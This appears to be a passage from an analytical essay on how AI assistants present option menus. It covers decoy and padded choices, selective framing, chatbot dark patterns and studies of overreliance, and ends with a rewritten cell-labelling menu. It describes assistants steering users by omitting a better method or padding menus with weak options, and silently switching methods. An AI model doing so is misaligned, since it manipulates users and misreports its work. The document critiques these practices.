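Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has forbidden them to steer users to serve the models' own agenda. It lists selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as possible forms of steering. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic rules out intentionally creating false impressions through selective framing. It also tells Claude to share relevant information by default, and treats any influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

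These rules come close to the disclosure standard, and Anthropic's default of sharing relevant information would favour naming the atlas. But both companies' rules depend largely on purpose, either an agenda or an intention. A model that pads a menu out of habit has neither, so it could comply with the wording of both rules. Published standards are also evidence of what developers want, and a model may behave differently.

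Researchers who study deceptive interfaces often disregard intent. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-rights organisation, published a list of 37 dark patterns in chatbots in May 2026. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) defines these as deceptive or manipulative designs that may undermine users' autonomy or wellbeing, including those that arise unintentionally. By that definition, a straw-man menu could qualify regardless of why the model produced it.

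Even so, none of the 37 patterns is a decoy or a deliberately weak alternative. The nearest is selective framing, in which a chatbot stresses some information and plays down or omits the rest. This describes the missing atlas well but not the padding. Another is reduced friction, in which one path is easier than the others. For example, a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests a break has a large black button for "Keep chatting" and faint text for the option to stop. A highlighted recommendation that the user accepts by pressing Enter is similar. Price comparison prevention, in which a company makes its products hard to compare, is almost the opposite of a straw man, which makes the comparison too easy.

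We can't infer much from the omission about whether decoys are common or harmful. Joshi and colleagues assembled their list from earlier catalogues of dark patterns and kept what seemed relevant to chatbots, especially those that people use for company and emotional support. They didn't set out to study coding agents or data analysis. They do recommend that companies avoid giving people only the appearance of choice, which fits the biologist's complaint, although they were writing about privacy settings.

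We also can't rely on users to report the problem. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites research in which people regarded some manipulative chatbot behaviour as ordinary help. A biologist who has never heard of the atlas wouldn't know it had been left out.

### Asking for the user's view first

Honest options help little if people don't examine them. One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation right away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful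 thinking benefited more.

Later results are less consistent. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note that Buçinca's team reported combined results for the designs, so the effect of asking for help alone is hard to determine. They also cite a 2024 study by Papenkordt in which people who requested explanations relied on the AI more. This led them to accept some correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, but it didn't reduce overreliance.

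Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs correctly. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer at once for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it only 27 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask, because they missed some good advice. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but that difference could have been due to chance.

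In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar it judged the faces to be. They did so for 12 per cent of pairs when the AI was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Those who requested the score were less likely to follow the AI, which suggests that they were already doubtful. Clicks on a "Why?" button beside a recommendation might therefore be more useful as a sign of doubt than as a way to correct misplaced trust. But they would be only a weak sign that the AI was wrong. By these figures, it would be wrong about 12 per cent of the time when someone clicked, compared with 7.5 per cent overall.

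The last experiment, with 86 people, most closely resembles asking for the user's view first. People gave their own answer and saw the AI's only if it disagreed. The researchers compared this with showing the AI's answer from the start. The table converts their percentages into mistakes per 1,000 pairs.

| | AI's answer shown from the start | Shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person's final answer also wrong | 21 | 28 |
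| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 56 | 40 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the difference in total mistakes was not. In their final answers, people shared more of the AI's mistakes when they answered first, and made fewer mistakes of their own when the AI was right. This is nearly the reverse of Kokje and colleagues' conclusion that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

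The explanation lies in how the researchers counted. Of the 28 mistakes in the first row, people made 19 on their own, and these went uncorrected because the AI gave the same wrong answer. In the other 9, people gave in to wrong advice, and the researchers compared only those 9 with the 21. But some of the 21 would also have been wrong without any advice. If about 19 would have been, as in the other group, then showing wrong advice from the start did very little harm. The AI was rarely wrong, so each figure in that row comes from only 258 decisions.

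With only two possible answers, the effect of a warning about disagreement depends entirely on whether the AI is right. If the AI is right, anyone who disagrees is wrong, and the warning can only help. If the AI is wrong, anyone who disagrees is right, and the warning can only hurt. Let a be the AI's accuracy. When the AI was right, 10.6 per cent of first answers disagreed with it, and people changed 59.2 per cent of those. When it was wrong, 74.4 per cent disagreed, and people changed 16.2 per cent of those. The gain in accuracy is then:

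gain = a × 0.106 × 0.592 − (1 − a) × 0.744 × 0.162

With an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time, people's accuracy rose from 88.3 to 93.2 per cent. This gain would fall to zero if the AI were right about 66 per cent of the time, assuming people deferred to it just as often.

The biologist could benefit from a similar design, in which the assistant asks for her view first and warns her if it disagrees. If she says she would name cells after their most active gene, the warning would save her from a serious mistake. But if she says "marker genes" and the assistant favours them too, she gets no warning and the atlas never comes up. She most needs to hear about a rival method when the assistant agrees with her, so it should name one whether or not it agrees.

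Asking first also takes time, which would be a nuisance when choosing the colour of a chart but matters little if asking is confined to important decisions. Suppose that asking takes a minute, and that a bad choice of method wastes a working week of 2,400 minutes. Asking then makes up for the time it takes if it prevents one such mistake in every 2,400 decisions.

### Building on the user's reasoning

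An assistant can respond to a user's reasons as well as her answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for investment decisions. RecommendAI made recommendations, while ExtendAI built on the reasons people gave for their own plans. ExtendAI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better decisions, but RecommendAI took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas.

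That last difference matters for the biologist. If she explains why she wants to use marker genes, an assistant that only extends her reasoning might help her find a better gene list, but she would still be looking in the wrong place. She needs someone to tell her about the atlas. An assistant could sensibly combine the two approaches by asking for her plan and reasons, pointing out the weakest step, and then naming one method she didn't mention. Reicherts and colleagues compared the two approaches with each other, so their study is not evidence that the combination works.

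The assistant could also check its own work against her reasons, which would help because a user's approval at the end is a weak safeguard. In Yang's experiment with 360 people, some received a letter asking to suspend an arrangement when the instruction had been to cancel it, and 75 per cent of them sent the letter. Most of those who sent it may have come to accept suspension, so that figure doesn't measure carelessness. But 11 of them sent the finished letter even though they said they still wanted to cancel.

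The biologist is even less likely to notice that the assistant has switched methods, because her finished document is a chart of coloured dots. An assistant that offers a choice of methods should therefore briefly report which one it actually ran and where its gene list or atlas came from. Piumsomboon proposes something similar for doctors, with badges that separate the AI's prognosis from the attending physician's input.

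### Unlabelled options and a best case for each

Developers could also remove the "Recommended" label and shuffle the options, which would stop the assistant from steering everyone toward the same one. No experiment described here has tested this on an AI menu, and there is good reason to be cautious.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 users take the first option without reading further. If the recommended method is right 80 per cent of the time and the alternatives 40 and 30 per cent, putting the recommendation first gives those users 16 right answers, while shuffling the options gives them 10 on average. If the alternatives are right 78 and 75 per cent of the time, shuffling gives them only about half a right answer fewer than putting the recommendation first. Shuffling is fairly safe when all the options are good, but harmful when some are weak options added to make the recommendation look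 better. It would help inattentive users only if the assistant often recommended the wrong option.

Hiding a recommendation also withholds information that the user may want. A biologist who asks an expert which method to use would be annoyed to get a shuffled list. Delaying the recommendation may be a better compromise. She would see the options, make a provisional choice, and then learn which one the assistant prefers and why. The face-matching experiments offer some support for delay, but their participants were judging photographs they could see. Nobody knows whether delay would help people choose between methods they had only just heard of.

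Another untested idea is to make the assistant state the strongest case for each alternative before listing it. But a fluent model can make a case for anything. For example, it could truthfully say that naming cells after their most active gene is fast, needs no outside data and gives the same result every time. It would be more demanding to ask the model when a specialist would choose the option over the recommended one. That question has a good answer for the atlas but none for the most active gene, so the assistant should drop the latter option.

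The findings on dissenting AIs are somewhat encouraging, but those dissenters were right whenever the majority was wrong. Making the strongest case for a bad method could lead people to choose it, so an experiment should count how many users switch to a worse option as well as how many reject a wrong recommendation.

### The cell-labelling menu, rewritten

Before offering any methods, the assistant should ask the biologist two things that she knows and it doesn't: whether the tissue is healthy, and how she would label the cells herself. Suppose she answers that half of her mice are sick and that she would probably use marker genes. The assistant could then write:

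**How should I label the cells?**

- **Reference atlas (recommended).** I would match your cells to ones that specialists have already labelled. This is the standard approach, but it may misname cell types that the atlas lacks, including ones that appear only in sick mice.
- **Published marker genes.** This is your own suggestion, and the better choice if no atlas covers your tissue. I would take the genes from a published list and show you the source, because a list from my memory could contain errors.
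- **Both, on 500 cells first.** This takes longer, but shows you where the two methods disagree before you commit yourself.

*I have not searched for newer methods. I can do that before you choose.*

The assistant could disclose its reason for listing each of these options, and a competent biologist could choose any of them. The list now includes the atlas, which the assistant recommends. The strongest alternative is therefore to use marker genes, and the assistant has said when that would be better. It also tells her at the end that the list may be incomplete.

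Her knowledge now affects the decision. If she expects the disease to produce an unusual type of immune cell, she has a reason to distrust the atlas for half of her mice, which makes the trial on 500 cells more appealing. If the two methods agree on 440 of them, she can spend an hour examining the other 60 to see whether they come mostly from the sick animals. She shouldn't treat the 440 as proven, since the atlas and the gene list could both be based on the same earlier study.

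This menu is about three times as long as the biologist's original one, and its descriptions are too long for the Codex format of January 2026, which allowed one short sentence per option. A user who meets ten such menus in an afternoon will stop reading them. The assistant would have to save them for choices that could change the biologist's conclusions, make the other choices itself and list those in the log. She would then also be relying on the assistant to decide which choices to show her.
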